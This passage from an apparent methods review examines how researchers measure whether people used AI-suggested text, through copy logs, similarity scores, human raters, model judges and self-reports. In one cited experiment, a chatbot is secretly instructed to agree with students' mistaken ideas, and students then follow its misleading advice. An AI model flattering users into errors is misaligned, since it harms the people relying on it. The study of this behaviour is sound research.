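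The researchers saved each essay in the late-access groups just before the chatbot became available, which allows a before-and-after comparison. Eight people in the 30-minute group had argued only against the company's offer by then. After getting access, they added an average of about two arguments in its favour that also appeared in the chatbot's responses.

One of them, P31, had already written the essay when they asked the chatbot whether the city should accept. The response listed "a clear end to ongoing obligations" among the advantages. A new passage in the final essay said the offer would bring "a clear end to ongoing litigations". The saved draft, like User 220's first answer, makes the influence much easier to see than a comparison of final texts alone. But someone might still have thought of the other side without the chatbot after 20 minutes with the documents.

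Zhi and colleagues also counted arguments that did not appear in the chatbot's responses. Given 30 minutes instead of 10, people without AI produced 2.10 more of these, but people with access throughout produced only 0.07 more. The researchers think this suggests that the chatbot limited people's own thinking. However, part of the difference comes from the counting method. Every argument counted for people without the chatbot, while people with continuous access received nearly twice as many valid arguments from it when given more time (6.73 against 3.52), which left fewer that could count as their own. The researchers also caution that participants may have independently thought of the same arguments the chatbot gave.

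### How much people copy, and what they do next

Reducing the log to whether someone copied text discards much of its information. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the length of each copied and pasted text, along with typing, deleting, scrolling and mouse movements. Their 77 participants ranked survival equipment, summarised an article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers planted errors in the chatbot's answers, such as false admission prices. In the summary and the trip plan, they measured overreliance as the share of planted errors that remained in the final text.

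To find patterns, they cut the sessions into overlapping windows of 10 to 60 seconds and had an algorithm group windows with similar sequences of actions. They then read typical sequences from groups that went with unusually high or low overreliance. In trip planning, the contrast was clear:

- High overreliance went with five or six copy-and-paste actions in 60 seconds, often of whole paragraphs, with no editing.
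- Low overreliance went with one to three such actions, and people sometimes typed and deleted after pasting.

Both kinds of participant copied, so a log that recorded only whether someone copied would not distinguish them. They differed in how often they copied, how much they copied each time, and in their later editing. Similarly, with article summaries, people who retained many errors scrolled quickly to a prominent spot and copied or pasted a long passage, while those who retained few made small corrections in particular places.

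This is good evidence that a detailed copy log provides information about the use of AI text. Liu and colleagues also interpret the log as showing a careless state of mind, which is less clear. People who paste more paragraphs with planted errors will have more errors in their final text unless they remove them, so part of the relationship is almost automatic. The counts also include text that people copied from the task page into the chatbot. Participants had only 15 minutes per task and were told to use the chatbot, so they may have pasted often to finish on time. The numbers describe typical sequences rather than averages over all participants, and the researchers say they have too little data to build a predictive model.

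A copy log can't show how closely people follow the AI in tasks like the equipment task, where they enter their rankings with clicks and don't need to copy anything. Some participants who relied heavily on the AI switched between the chatbot and the task page three or four times in ten seconds, looking at the AI's list and clicking once each time. Several reported that they had kept most of its ranking.

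### Accepted whole, then mostly deleted

The opposite error, in which someone inserts AI text but doesn't keep it, is easiest to see in programming. Javahar, Budhrani and colleagues (2025), in *Cracking CodeWhisperer*, studied students using Amazon's CodeWhisperer, which suggests code and comments as a programmer types. Participant 10 accepted the suggested comment "Write a program that prints your favorite color," deleted more than half of it, leaving "Write a program tha", and completed the sentence with an instruction about renaming files.

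An acceptance log would record this suggestion as accepted in full, and a rater who counted any borrowed phrase might also say the student had used it. But the student wanted a program that had nothing to do with colours and kept only words that almost anybody would use to begin such an instruction, so accepting the suggestion just saved a few keystrokes.

In the same study, a plugin logged ten students' changes to their files, and the researchers looked for the AI-generated lines in the finished programs. They found matches for 974 of the 1,812 inserted lines (54%). The rest had been changed or removed. The share with a match rose from 39% in the first pair of tasks to 58% in the second and 68% in the third, which may reflect harder tasks, growing familiarity with the tool, or both. The counts are approximate because the plugin inferred which insertions came from the AI.

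Whole suggestions can survive much less often than individual lines. In the programming data that Davalos and Zhang analysed, only 13.7% of accepted completions remained intact. A long completion is no longer intact after one edit, even if most of its lines still match.

A suggestion can also be useful even if the user later deletes it. The students often wrote comments as instructions to CodeWhisperer and removed them once the code had appeared. In the first tasks, only 34 of 89 AI-generated comment lines were kept. Someone who accepts a suggested comment, lets the tool generate code from it and then deletes the comment has still benefited from the suggestion.

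In an earlier round of the study, Javahar and colleagues watched screen recordings and labelled accepting a suggestion separately from typing something similar by hand. The plugin used later could not make this distinction because it recorded changes to the file but not the suggestions the student had seen.

### Missed use and copying without use

People used AI text without copying it in every kind of task here, and Ashktorab and colleagues' button only partly explains this. How often they did so is much less certain. In the poetry experiment, 44% of the answers with high or complete overlap involved no copying, but some of that overlap would exist without the AI. Of the 33 people who described importing AI text into their essays, at least 20 did so without copying. That lower bound doesn't depend on overlap, but it does depend on how the researchers interpreted the descriptions.

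How often people copy seems to depend heavily on the form of the AI's text. The poetry readers had a complete answer in front of them, and 31% of their answers involved copying. Of the essay writers with chatbot access, only 10% copied, and many used the chatbot to summarise documents or check facts. A low copying rate may therefore mean that people are asking for a different kind of help. In *NIRVANA* (2026), a collection of recorded student writing sessions, one participant asked ChatGPT for a complete essay, used it as a reference and pasted none of it.

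Ideas can spread in this way even when the log correctly separates AI text from typed text. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), topics that an AI writing assistant suggested more often also appeared more often in the final text, including the parts people had typed themselves. People might have written about some of those topics without the AI, so the correlation alone can't show how many came from its suggestions.

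Copying without use seems to be rarer in prose than in programming. In the poetry experiment, 49 of the 238 answers that involved copying (21%) had low overlap. This is an upper limit on copying without use, because some of these people, like P178, kept the few words they had copied. Ashktorab and colleagues' raters found no use in 9% of the answers with a copy event. Programmers routinely insert a suggestion to test it or to get a starting point, so an insertion is a much poorer guide to what the finished file contains. In a prose task, a researcher can usually infer from a copy event that some AI text survived, but can infer little from the absence of one about whether the writer used the AI.

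## Measuring use by comparing the texts

When researchers compare the final text with the AI suggestion, a retyped sentence counts as much as a pasted one. They need the exact suggestion, the final text and a formula for measuring how similar the two texts are. The choice of formula matters because two reasonable formulas can lead to different conclusions about which of two writers used the AI.

### Four measures and one suggestion

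Suppose an AI offers this sentence to people writing about remote work: "Working from home saves commuting time, but new staff learn less without colleagues nearby." Three invented writers then submit a sentence each:

- **Verbatim:** the suggestion, unchanged.
- **Paraphrased:** "Remote work spares people the commute, but beginners pick up fewer skills when nobody experienced is around."
- **Independent:** "Working from home saves me money, but I miss seeing my colleagues." This writer never saw the suggestion.

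Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The suggestion has 14 distinct words and the independent sentence has 12. They share six ("working", "from", "home", "saves", "but" and "colleagues"), so the score is 6 / (14 + 12 − 6) = 0.30. The paraphrase shares only "but" with the suggestion and scores 1/30, or 0.03.

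The longest shared passage is the longest run of consecutive words that appears in both texts. For the independent sentence it is "working from home saves", four words out of 12.

Edit distance is the smallest number of changes that turn one text into the other, where a change adds, removes or replaces one word. (Many programs count characters instead.) To get from the suggestion to the independent sentence, you replace "commuting time" with "me money", replace "new staff learn less" with "I miss seeing my", and delete "without" and "nearby". That makes eight changes, while turning the suggestion into the paraphrase takes 16.

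Similarity of meaning needs a language model. The model turns each text into a long list of numbers, known as an embedding, and its training gives texts with similar meanings similar lists. Researchers usually compare two lists *a* and *b* by their cosine similarity:

cosine = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b).

If the two texts had the embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), each vector would have length 5 and the cosine would be (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the cosine depends on the embedding model.

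| Final text | Jaccard | Longest shared passage | Edit distance | Similarity of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | 1.00 | 14 of 14 words | 0 | 1 |
| Paraphrased | 0.03 | 1 of 17 words | 16 | Probably high |
| Independent | 0.30 | 4 of 12 words | 8 | Probably moderate |

All three word-based measures detect the verbatim copy, but they make the person who took both of the AI's claims look less influenced than the person who never saw them. An embedding should do better, but it would still show some similarity between the AI's text and the independent sentence, which is about the same topic and also weighs an advantage against a drawback.

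A long essay can also have a low Jaccard similarity and a high edit distance even when it contains the whole suggestion. If someone pastes the 14-word suggestion into an essay with 100 other different words, Jaccard similarity falls to 14/114, or 0.12, and the edit distance rises by at least 100. The longest shared passage is still 14 words.

For longer texts, a more useful figure is the share of the final text that also appears in the AI's output. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, calculated this share for people who wrote short stories or product pitches with a chatbot. They cut each final text into overlapping sequences of *n* words and counted the sequences that appeared in any of the chatbot's responses. They excluded sequences that also appeared in the prompt that led to the response, because the writer had supplied them. Otherwise,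 someone who asked the chatbot to correct the spelling of their own story would seem to have taken nearly all of it from the AI.

Jo and Raghavan set *n* at 10 for stories of 250–350 words and at 3 for pitches of 100–125 words. In a text as short as a pitch, a few small edits can break up every ten-word run and hide a lot of reuse. But three-word runs match by coincidence more often, and everyone writing a pitch had the same list of camera features. A phrase from that list could count as AI text if the chatbot used it too and the writer hadn't put it in the prompt. The median share of AI text was 87% among people rewarded for technical quality and 67% among those rewarded for originality. The first group had more reason to repeat the listed features, so some of the gap may come from the list. The main conclusions held when Jo and Raghavan used ten-word runs for the pitches, which suggests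 the list isn't the whole explanation.

They also tried a version with embeddings, which counted a sentence as AI text if its cosine similarity to an AI sentence was at least 0.85. The two versions ranked people in almost the same order, with correlations of at least 0.94 for stories and 0.89 for pitches. This agreement is reassuring about close paraphrase but less so about borrowed ideas, because they set the threshold high to avoid counting sentences that merely shared a topic.

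### How much people share with a suggestion they never saw

The independent sentence in the example scored 0.30 without any AI influence. Any overlap score includes some similarity of this kind, and the only way to measure it is to score text written by people who had no access to the suggestion. Welzel and Vincent built their experiment around this comparison.

The participants read O. Henry's short story "After Twenty Years", in which Bob returns to meet his old friend Jimmy, as they agreed 20 years earlier. Jimmy is now a policeman, and Bob is a wanted man. In one task, participants judged whether Bob had been wise to keep the appointment, and in the other they rewrote the ending from Jimmy's point of view. Each person had an AI suggestion for only one of the tasks. The suggestion for the judgement was a complete answer of about 155 words, while the one for the rewrite was only a five-point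 outline and a suggested focus.

Everyone who had help with a task saw the same suggestion, so Welzel and Vincent could score all the responses against it, including those by people who never saw it. They recruited 54 people and excluded seven who appeared to have pasted in text from other AI tools, which left 47. The exclusions matter for the baseline because hidden AI use by people without a suggestion would probably make their writing more like the AI's.

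They used Jaccard similarity, an embedding measure and two others. The third, which they describe as structural, compares the dictionary forms of words and their grammatical class, so "waited" and "waits" both count as the verb "wait". It doesn't account for word order, so it is closer to a refined vocabulary measure. The fourth labels each sentence positive, negative or neutral and checks how well the labels match. Each cell in the table gives the average without the AI, then the average with it. An asterisk marks a difference with a p-value of 0.05 or less.

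| Measure | Both tasks | Judging Bob (full answer) | Rewriting the ending (outline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | 0.093, 0.108* | 0.104, 0.128* | 0.082, 0.087 |
| Words and grammatical class | 0.025, 0.042* | 0.035, 0.061* | 0.015, 0.021 |
| Similarity of meaning | 0.642, 0.676 | 0.670, 0.707 | 0.615, 0.643 |
| Sentiment | 0.040, 0.092* | 0.070, 0.147* | 0.011, 0.036* |

People who had never seen the suggestion scored 0.093 for Jaccard similarity to it and 0.642 for similarity in meaning. Seeing it raised these scores by 0.015 and 0.034, so about 86% of the Jaccard score with the AI would have been there anyway. Without this comparison, a reader might wrongly conclude that about 11% of the words came from the suggestion, or that the responses were two-thirds the same in meaning.

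The wording of the task accounts for some of this. The AI's suggestion for judging Bob begins with 12 consecutive words from the question, "Bob's decision to wait at the old restaurant site for twenty years". Anyone who started by restating the question would share that passage with the AI, and it would count as copying under a measure based on the longest shared passage. Participants also had to give two details from the story. The AI quoted three lines, and a participant who picked the same lines would match those too.

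The difference in meaning was not statistically significant (p = 0.086), but the suggestion may still have affected meaning. The scores rose in both tasks, and 47 people are too few to detect a small change reliably. The Jaccard result only just reached the usual threshold (p = 0.050). The comparison across both tasks is also noisy, because each person's score with the AI comes from one task and their score without it from the other. Comparing people within the same task gives a clearer Jaccard difference for the full answer (p = 0.003).

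Even there, the measure can't reliably identify which individuals saw the suggestion. If the scores follow a bell-shaped curve, a cutoff halfway between the two averages would flag about 66% of the people who had seen the full answer and about 30% of those who hadn't. A researcher can use the baseline to estimate an average effect on a group, but not to reliably tell whether one person used the AI.

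Welzel and Vincent found larger effects for the full answer than for the outline. This is expected, since an outline offers few sentences to reuse. But each kind of help came with a different task, so the task may explain part of the difference. Welzel and Vincent ran a dozen related tests on these measures and describe their results as exploratory.

A baseline from unaided writing has to use the same task, formula and AI text. This is easy when everyone sees the same suggestion. In chatbot experiments each person receives different text, so researchers have to score the unaided writing against the responses other people received. Zhi and colleagues did not do this for their council essays.

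### Coverage and continuity in long reports

In longer projects, people may exchange dozens of messages with a chatbot and then write a report that reuses scattered sentences and paragraphs from its replies. Lepine, Kim and colleagues (2026) developed a measure for such work in *Precision Proactivity*. They paid 34 finance professionals to spend up to ten hours valuing a fictional tyre manufacturer with help from ChatGPT. ChatGPT's responses averaged 404 words.

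Lepine and colleagues matched sentences in each report with sentences in the chatbot's responses by similarity of meaning. They accepted only matches above a threshold and limited how many matches a sentence could have, so that one general remark by the AI couldn't account for a whole page. They then calculated two quantities:

- **Coverage** is the fraction of the report's content that matches something in the responses.
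- **Continuity** is the extent to which the matches form unbroken runs.

Continuity helps separate reuse from coincidence. Two people describing the same company will write some similar sentences, but they are much less likely to write five in a row. The researchers combined the two quantities into one score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures the most variation among the observations. They did this separately for each part of the valuation, such as choosing a discount rate.

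They also scored each chatbot response by how much of it ended up in the report. They counted only content that the response introduced, excluding repetition and anything the professional had supplied. This matters because people doing this kind of work may give the chatbot figures and ask it to explain or reformat them.

A combined score of this type has no natural zero. The values ran from about −1.2 to 4.9, and 0 means roughly average use, not none. Researchers can use the score to rank people or parts of a report, but not to work out what fraction of the text the AI wrote.

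Parts of the reports with more AI content also received better marks from financial experts. An increase of one standard deviation in the use score went with about 0.35 more points on a scale from 0 to 5, after allowing for cognitive load and experience. The professionals chose how much AI text to use, so this doesn't show that using more of it improved their work. The association may also come partly from the measure itself. A correct valuation of this company has to contain certain statements, so professionals who worked them out alone would get a higher use score if the chatbot had also got them right. The paper's validation tests concern cognitive load and don't address this possibility.

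### A score that takes the highest of three

Another approach is to calculate several measures and keep the largest. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, asked 21 people to write opinion pieces on remote work with a chatbot and warned some of them that an AI detection tool would check the result. To find out whether the warning changed how much AI text they submitted, Tabach compared each submission *S* with each AI message *A* in three ways:

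- **Short phrases:** the share of three-word sequences in *S* that also appear in *A*.
- **One long paste:** the longest identical run of characters, divided by the length of *S*.
- **Total matching text:** 2M / (length of S + length of A), where M is the combined length of all the matching runs.

The overlap score is the highest of the three values, taken from whichever AI message scores highest. Across the 41 submissions, the median was 0.978 without the warning and 0.953 with it. Most people in both groups evidently submitted an AI message almost word for word, and only six submissions scored close to zero.

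Tabach included the third measure to catch people who rearrange the AI's paragraphs, but it uses the formula of a standard Python routine that matches passages only in order. Swapping the two halves of an AI message would therefore reduce this measure to about 0.5. Nearly all the three-word sequences would survive, though, so the score, which is the maximum of the measures, would still be close to 1. This is a good argument for using several measures. But taking the maximum also makes the score depend on whichever measure is most easily inflated by coincidence. The independent sentence about working from home would score at least 0.36 because of its first four words alone, although a coincidence that short would matter much less in a 300-word essay.

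A score near 1 doesn't show who did the thinking. As Tabach points out, one writer might paste the chatbot's first draft and another might paste a version they had spent ten minutes refining, and both would get the same score. The formula also lacks Jo and Raghavan's check on the prompts, so someone who wrote an essay, asked the chatbot to fix the commas and submitted the corrected version would score almost 1. The score can also be too low, because it compares the submission with one message at a time. An essay taken half from one AI message and half from another might score only about 0.5.

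### Shared sources and obvious answers

Overlap without use is most likely when the writer and the AI work from the same documents, or when a question has one obvious answer. Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) checked for overlap due to shared documents in *Who Thinks First?*, an experiment in which 398 people wrote essays about the four-day working week using summaries of four sources. One group had no AI and another had an ordinary chatbot. A third group, "Engage-to-Unlock", could ask the chatbot for guidance from the start, but it would write text for them only after they had stated a position and an argument for it. The fourth group had the same restrictions on a timer.

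The researchers searched each essay for runs of at least eight consecutive words from the source summaries and, separately, from the chatbot's responses. "Coverage" is the average share of an essay within such runs, "match" is the share of essays with at least one, and "paste" is the share of people who pasted anything from that source.

| Group | Sources: coverage | Sources: match | Sources: paste | AI: coverage | AI: match | AI: paste |
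|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.9% | 46.5% | 15.2% | – | – | – |
| Ordinary chatbot | 2.9% | 39.8% | 8.2% | 47.2% | 71.4% | 40.8% |
| Engage-to-Unlock | 4.5% | 47.7% | 12.1% | 27.3% | 46.7% | 29.9% |
| Timed unlock | 5.4% | 52.1% | 11.7% | 24.5% | 38.3% | 25.5% |

This makes the AI figures much easier to trust. With the ordinary chatbot, text from the sources made up only 2.9% of the average essay. Even if the chatbot had quoted all of it too, that would explain only about 3 of the 47 percentage points of AI coverage. Nearly all the word-for-word overlap must have come from somewhere else, most likely the chatbot itself.

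The figures for matches are less reliable. Of the 98 people with the ordinary chatbot, 70 shared at least one eight-word run with its text, but only 40 had pasted from it. At least 30 people had matching text without a logged paste. Some of them probably retyped it. Others may have quoted the same source passage as the chatbot, which is enough to produce a match. When the researchers had a model write 100 essays from the same sources, 74 contained an eight-word run from those sources. Removing the source passages before searching for AI text would show how many of these people matched only because of a shared quotation.

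Long matches can arise without pasting. In the group without AI, 46 of the 99 members had an eight-word run from the sources in their text, but only 15 had pasted from the sources, so at least 31 had such a run without a logged paste.

The source check covers only wording. Su and colleagues caution that shared ideas, or paraphrases of the same sources, could still make essays similar in meaning. An eight-word search would miss the similarity between two people's answers if each explained in their own words that a shorter week had reduced burnout. Obvious answers can also be similar without a shared document. Asked for a drawback of remote work, many people will mention loneliness, and so will a chatbot. Only a baseline from people without the AI can show how often that happens.

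### Borrowed ideas in new words

The opposite error is clearest in Welzel and Vincent's outline task. When asked afterwards, 22 of the 23 people given the outline said they had used it, compared with only 15 of the 24 given the full answer (group sizes are calculated from the averages in the paper). Yet the measures showed no significant effect of the outline on wording or meaning, while they showed a clear effect of the full answer on wording.

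Both findings can be right. An outline with instructions to begin with Jimmy's emotions and end with his lasting feelings can shape a whole scene that uses almost none of the outline's words. Of the 37 people who reported using either suggestion, 22 said it had given them direction and only 10 mentioned wording or paraphrasing. An embedding of the finished scene might also miss this influence, because a story and a list of instructions for writing it are different kinds of text.

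Editing can also remove shared wording but leave deeper similarities. Jo and Raghavan compared the stories with one another and found that the AI's first drafts were much more alike in wording than stories people wrote without AI. This difference had almost disappeared by the time people submitted their stories, but most of the embedding measures still showed the AI-assisted stories to be more alike. Those measures respond to style as well as content, so it's unclear how much of the remaining similarity came from borrowed ideas.

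People can also lower a similarity score on purpose. Welzel and Vincent built an editor that uses a set of bars to show how similar the writer's text is to the AI's, and tried it with four students. One student described trying to make the bars "go lower, like down, down". Rewording a sentence would lower the bars even if the student had not reconsidered the idea in it.

Researchers can still trace an idea after people reword it if the idea is wrong enough to stand out, like the false suggestions in Ashktorab and colleagues' experiment. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a five-day experiment on personalised chatbots, included a final task in which people listed alternative uses for a household object and some of the AI's suggestions were impossible. This method measures only how often people accept bad ideas, though, and people who reject an absurd suggestion may still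 take a sensible one from the same list.

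## Judgements of use by raters and by the writers themselves

A rater who compares an AI suggestion with the final text can recognise an idea even when it has been completely reworded, which a similarity score may miss. But raters may disagree about what counts as the same idea, and they may be unable to tell whether the writer took it from the suggestion or thought of it independently. Writers know more about where their ideas came from, but they forget, and some have reasons not to disclose AI help.

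### Setting up a rating study

Researchers have to decide whether raters will label whole texts, sentences or ideas. Suppose a 12-sentence letter includes one sentence pasted from an AI. If raters label whole texts, the letter counts as use, just as it would if the AI had written all of it. If they label sentences, only 1 of the 12 counts. Researchers often care most about ideas, but somebody must divide each text into ideas, and two people will often divide it differently. One person can mark the divisions so that all the raters label the same list.

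Raters need to see the task, the suggestion, the final text and any documents the writer worked from. Without the suggestion, they would be guessing whether the writer used it. In *It was 80% me, 20% AI* (Hwang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 30 keen readers read work by professional writers and could not tell passages written with GPT-4 from passages written without it.

Raters should not see the copy log or know which experimental group a writer was in. A draft saved before the suggestion appeared is very informative, but if only one group has such drafts, seeing one reveals the writer's group. Raters can first label every text without seeing any drafts, then relabel the texts that have drafts with the drafts shown.

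The categories need written definitions and examples of borderline cases. A simple scheme has three levels:

- **Direct use:** the text repeats at least five consecutive words of the suggestion, not counting words from the question.
- **Indirect use:** the text contains an idea from the suggestion that the question did not raise and that few people would think of unprompted.
- **No use:** neither applies.

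Suppose a town asks residents whether its library should open on Sundays, and an AI offers them this answer: "Opening on Sundays would help people who work all week. The library could pay for it by closing on Monday mornings, when few people visit." Five residents then reply.

| Final text | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A. "Opening on Sundays would help people who work all week, and I'm one of them." | Direct | Repeats most of a sentence |
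| B. "Yes. Shut for a few hours early in the week, when it's empty anyway, and the extra day costs nothing." | Indirect | Takes the plan for paying and rewords it |
| C. "No. Staff deserve a weekend like everyone else." | None | Shares no idea with the suggestion |
| D. "Yes, because people with jobs can't visit during the week." | None (borderline) | Gives a reason that many people would give |
| E. "Closing on Monday mornings would be a mistake, because that's when the toddler group meets." | Indirect (borderline) | Argues against a plan that only the suggestion raised |

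Ashktorab and colleagues' yes-or-no statement would probably group texts A, B and E together. Text D is the hardest to judge because its writer may well have taken the reason from the AI. The rule therefore misses some real uses in order to avoid counting coincidences. Researchers looking for contaminated training data might prefer the opposite rule. Raters need to know which ideas are common to apply either rule, and answers written without AI are also useful for this.

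At least two people should then label the texts without consulting each other. Suppose two raters label 50 replies about the library:

| | Rater 2: direct | Rater 2: indirect | Rater 2: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: direct | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Rater 1: indirect | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Rater 1: none | 0 | 4 | 14 |

They agree on 38 of the 50 replies, a proportion of 0.76. Chance agreement is 0.346, so kappa is (0.76 − 0.346) / (1 − 0.346) = 0.63. Kappa is 0.87 for direct use against everything else, but only 0.34 for indirect use against everything else. A study about borrowed ideas could therefore report the overall 0.63 even though its findings depend mainly on the less reliable indirect-use label.

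The raters' disagreement is also hard to see from the totals. Rater 1 finds some use in 64% of the 50 replies and rater 2 in 62%, but they disagree on nine replies. Both find use in 27 and both find none in 14. Depending on how the raters settle the other nine, the rate of use could be anywhere from 54% to 72%.

Researchers should calculate the agreement between raters before the raters discuss disputed texts or pass them to a third person. They should also keep the original labels, because the final labels won't show how much the raters disagreed.

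### Direct and indirect use without raters

The best-known figures for direct and indirect use come from an older study in which nobody rated use. *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations in Text-based Peer-to-Peer Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2022) tested a program called HAILEY on users of TalkLife, a website where people support one another through mental health problems. HAILEY used a model adapted from GPT-2 to suggest more empathic wording. For example, it might suggest replacing "Don't worry!" with "It must be a real struggle!" In the experiment, 139 people could use HAILEY while replying to ten posts each.

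Sharma and colleagues report that 64.62% of participants used the suggestions directly, 18.46% indirectly and 16.92% not at all. They counted direct use by an acceptance event, a click on the Insert or Replace button. They counted indirect use by a text comparison, which required the embedding of the participant's changes to have a cosine similarity above 95% to the embedding of the suggested edits.

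The percentages are easy to misquote because they are shares of people, and only some participants are included. An algorithm grouped participants by how often they consulted HAILEY, how they used its suggestions and whether they asked for alternatives. The researchers then merged and corrected the groups and left out 23 people who fitted more than one. Of the remaining 116, 65 had consulted HAILEY "often". The three percentages correspond exactly to 42, 12 and 11 of these 65 people, so they almost certainly exclude the 18 who always consulted HAILEY, the seven who did so once and the 26 who never did. Someone in the direct group may also have reworded a suggestion in some of their ten replies.

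Comparing only the participant's changes with the suggested edits was a good idea because it keeps text already in the draft from counting as borrowed. The 95% threshold is more doubtful. One participant said HAILEY had given "direction on what [should] be said", which they put in their own words, and such a reply could easily fall below the threshold. Sympathetic replies are also full of stock phrases that could match by coincidence. The control group's 161 members, who answered the same sets of posts without suggestions, could provide a baseline for such matches.

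### Whether the advice was good and whether people followed it

Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, went beyond use and classified reliance, for which they also had to judge the AI's advice. They asked 24 students to fix two faulty machine-learning programs. Each student had one chatbot that the researchers had instructed to go along with mistaken ideas, and one without that instruction. The raters divided each session into stretches with a single goal, such as getting one feature to work, and put every stretch into one of five categories:

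| Category | The chatbot's reply | What the student did |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | Confirmed a mistaken idea | Acted on it |
| Under-reliance | Was helpful | Ignored it |
| Appropriate reliance on the AI | Was helpful | Acted on it |
| Appropriate reliance on oneself | Confirmed a mistaken idea | Ignored it |
| Conceptual | Explained something | Changed no code |

Students spent significantly more of their time over-relying on the agreeable chatbot than on the other one. The five categories show this large difference, but a simple measure of whether students followed the AI would not have, because they relied on the two chatbots about equally often. One student, P5, asked the agreeable chatbot a question based on a mistaken idea, received irrelevant code and spent several turns trying to make it run. P5 said afterwards, "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

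This scheme works because Bo and colleagues planted four errors in each program and knew how to fix them. Raters of an essay on the four-day week have no list of known errors and fixes. The scheme may also miss borrowed ideas. If a student asks for an explanation, changes nothing at first, and applies what they learned ten minutes later without asking again, the explanation counts as "conceptual" even though it shaped the program.

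Two researchers independently labelled six of the 48 sessions. Kappa averaged 0.71, ranging from 0.58 for the outcome of a code change to 0.82 for the kind of change. As in the library example, raters agreed more on what someone had done than on the result. The two researchers had decided beforehand to revise their definitions until kappa reached 0.60, a standard that the library ratings would also meet. Revising definitions this way is sensible, but the published figures come from the last round of revision, so agreement might have been lower on the other 42 sessions, which were not used to work out the definitions.

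The main rater had also designed the chatbots and run the sessions, and the second had watched two of the sessions. Bo and colleagues argue that an outsider might not have understood the long sequences of actions without the notes from the sessions. That may be true, but a rater who expects the agreeable chatbot to mislead people may see over-reliance more readily in sessions with that chatbot. Hiding the condition would have been difficult because the chatbot's replies reveal it, but the team could have asked someone who did not know the hypothesis to label a sample.

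### What raters cannot see

The resident who wrote text B might already have had the idea of closing early in the week when the AI suggested it. A careful rater would still label this indirect use, because the text would be the same. Even full agreement between raters can't rule this out, since they all see the same match and none of them knows what the writer had already thought of.

Raters are more likely to make this error when they know that every writer saw the suggestion, because they then tend to look for traces of it. Researchers can reduce the bias by also pairing the suggestion with answers from people who never saw it, and telling raters that some of the answers are of this kind. These answers also provide the kind of baseline that Ashktorab and colleagues did not report. If raters judge that the suggestion was used in 60 of 100 answers by people who saw it and in 15 of 100 by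 people who didn't, some of the 60 are probably coincidences too.

### Language models as judges

Labelling thousands of texts by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly use a language model instead. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) did this with fact-checking notes on the social network X. The usual roles are reversed there, since X's language model, Grok, drafts a note about a misleading post, people suggest improvements, and Grok revises the note. The researchers wanted to know which suggestions Grok had used in its revision.

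For each suggestion, Grok received the old note, the new note and the suggestion, and judged whether the new note incorporated the suggestion fully, partly or not at all. The instructions came from X's published code. Under them, Grok can answer "yes" or "partially" only if the note changed in a way specifically requested in the suggestion, and must answer "no" if in doubt.

Including the old note is better than comparing a suggestion with only the final text, because anything the note already contained doesn't count. But the comparison can't show which suggestion caused a change. If five people ask for a better source and the next version has one, all five suggestions can get a "yes". Grok may also have found the source by itself, since the system checks for new developments before it revises a note.

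By these labels, 37.7% of criticisms of sources and 31.3% of suggestions about wording or format entered the next version, compared with 4% of objections to AI-written notes and 1.2% of personal value judgements. Much of this difference is probably real, but some of it may come from the judge, which is instructed to answer "no" if in doubt. That instruction will apply more often to vague complaints, where it is hard to say what a matching change would look like, than to easily checked requests such as putting sources on a new line. It is also hard for a new version of a note to incorporate the suggestion "Note not needed".

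De and colleagues validated a different set of labels well. They had another model, GPT-5.5, sort the suggestions by intent, by the evidence they included and by how easy they were to act on. Two people then labelled 100 suggestions that had not been used to develop the categories.

| Label | Kappa between the two people | Kappa between the model and each person |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | 0.88 | 0.78 and 0.85 |
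| Evidence | 0.98 | 0.89 and 0.91 |
| Ease of acting on it | 0.95 | 0.64 and 0.61 |

In the last row, the two people agreed almost perfectly and the model still did much worse, so a model can do badly on a task that people find clear. The researchers report no such check for the incorporation labels, which are the ones that resemble a judgement of use.

Models may also handle a middle category differently from people. Bo and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of their two chatbots had agreed more with the user, or whether they were equal. On open-ended questions, GPT-4o called them equal about 2% of the time, while a person who checked some of the same questions did so 33% of the time. A model that so rarely chooses the middle option would be a poor judge for a scheme in which the middle label, indirect use, is of most interest.

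A researcher who wants to use a model as a judge of AI use therefore needs a test against people that covers several things:

- At least two people label a random sample of texts without seeing the model's labels. Their agreement with each other shows how well-defined the task is.
- The researcher reports the model's errors for each label and each experimental group. A judge that misses more indirect use in one group than in another will create a difference between the groups.
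- The sample contains enough of the rarer labels. If 100 texts include 15 indirect uses and the model detects 12, its sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 96%.
- Some texts have a known answer, such as paraphrases that the researcher commissioned and answers by people who never saw the suggestion.
- The researcher settles the instructions before drawing the sample and repeats the test if the model changes.

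A model that passes can match the raters' judgements of which texts resemble a suggestion, but it has no more information than they do about what the writer was already thinking.

### What writers know and what they remember

The writer of text B knows, at least for a while, whether the plan for Monday mornings was their own. Writers also know whether they read the suggestion and whether they had another chatbot open. To learn this, researchers have to ask in a way that invites a full answer. Welzel and Vincent found in a trial run that time limits and requests for "brief" answers produced shallow replies, so they removed both and added a small bonus to encourage fuller reflections.

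People also differ in what they mean by "using" AI, as *Co-Writing with AI* (2026) points out. A student who has a chatbot check an argument and then changes nothing may report using AI, while one who takes an outline from it but writes every sentence themselves may not. The poetry readers may also have differed in what they counted as use when they reported their own.

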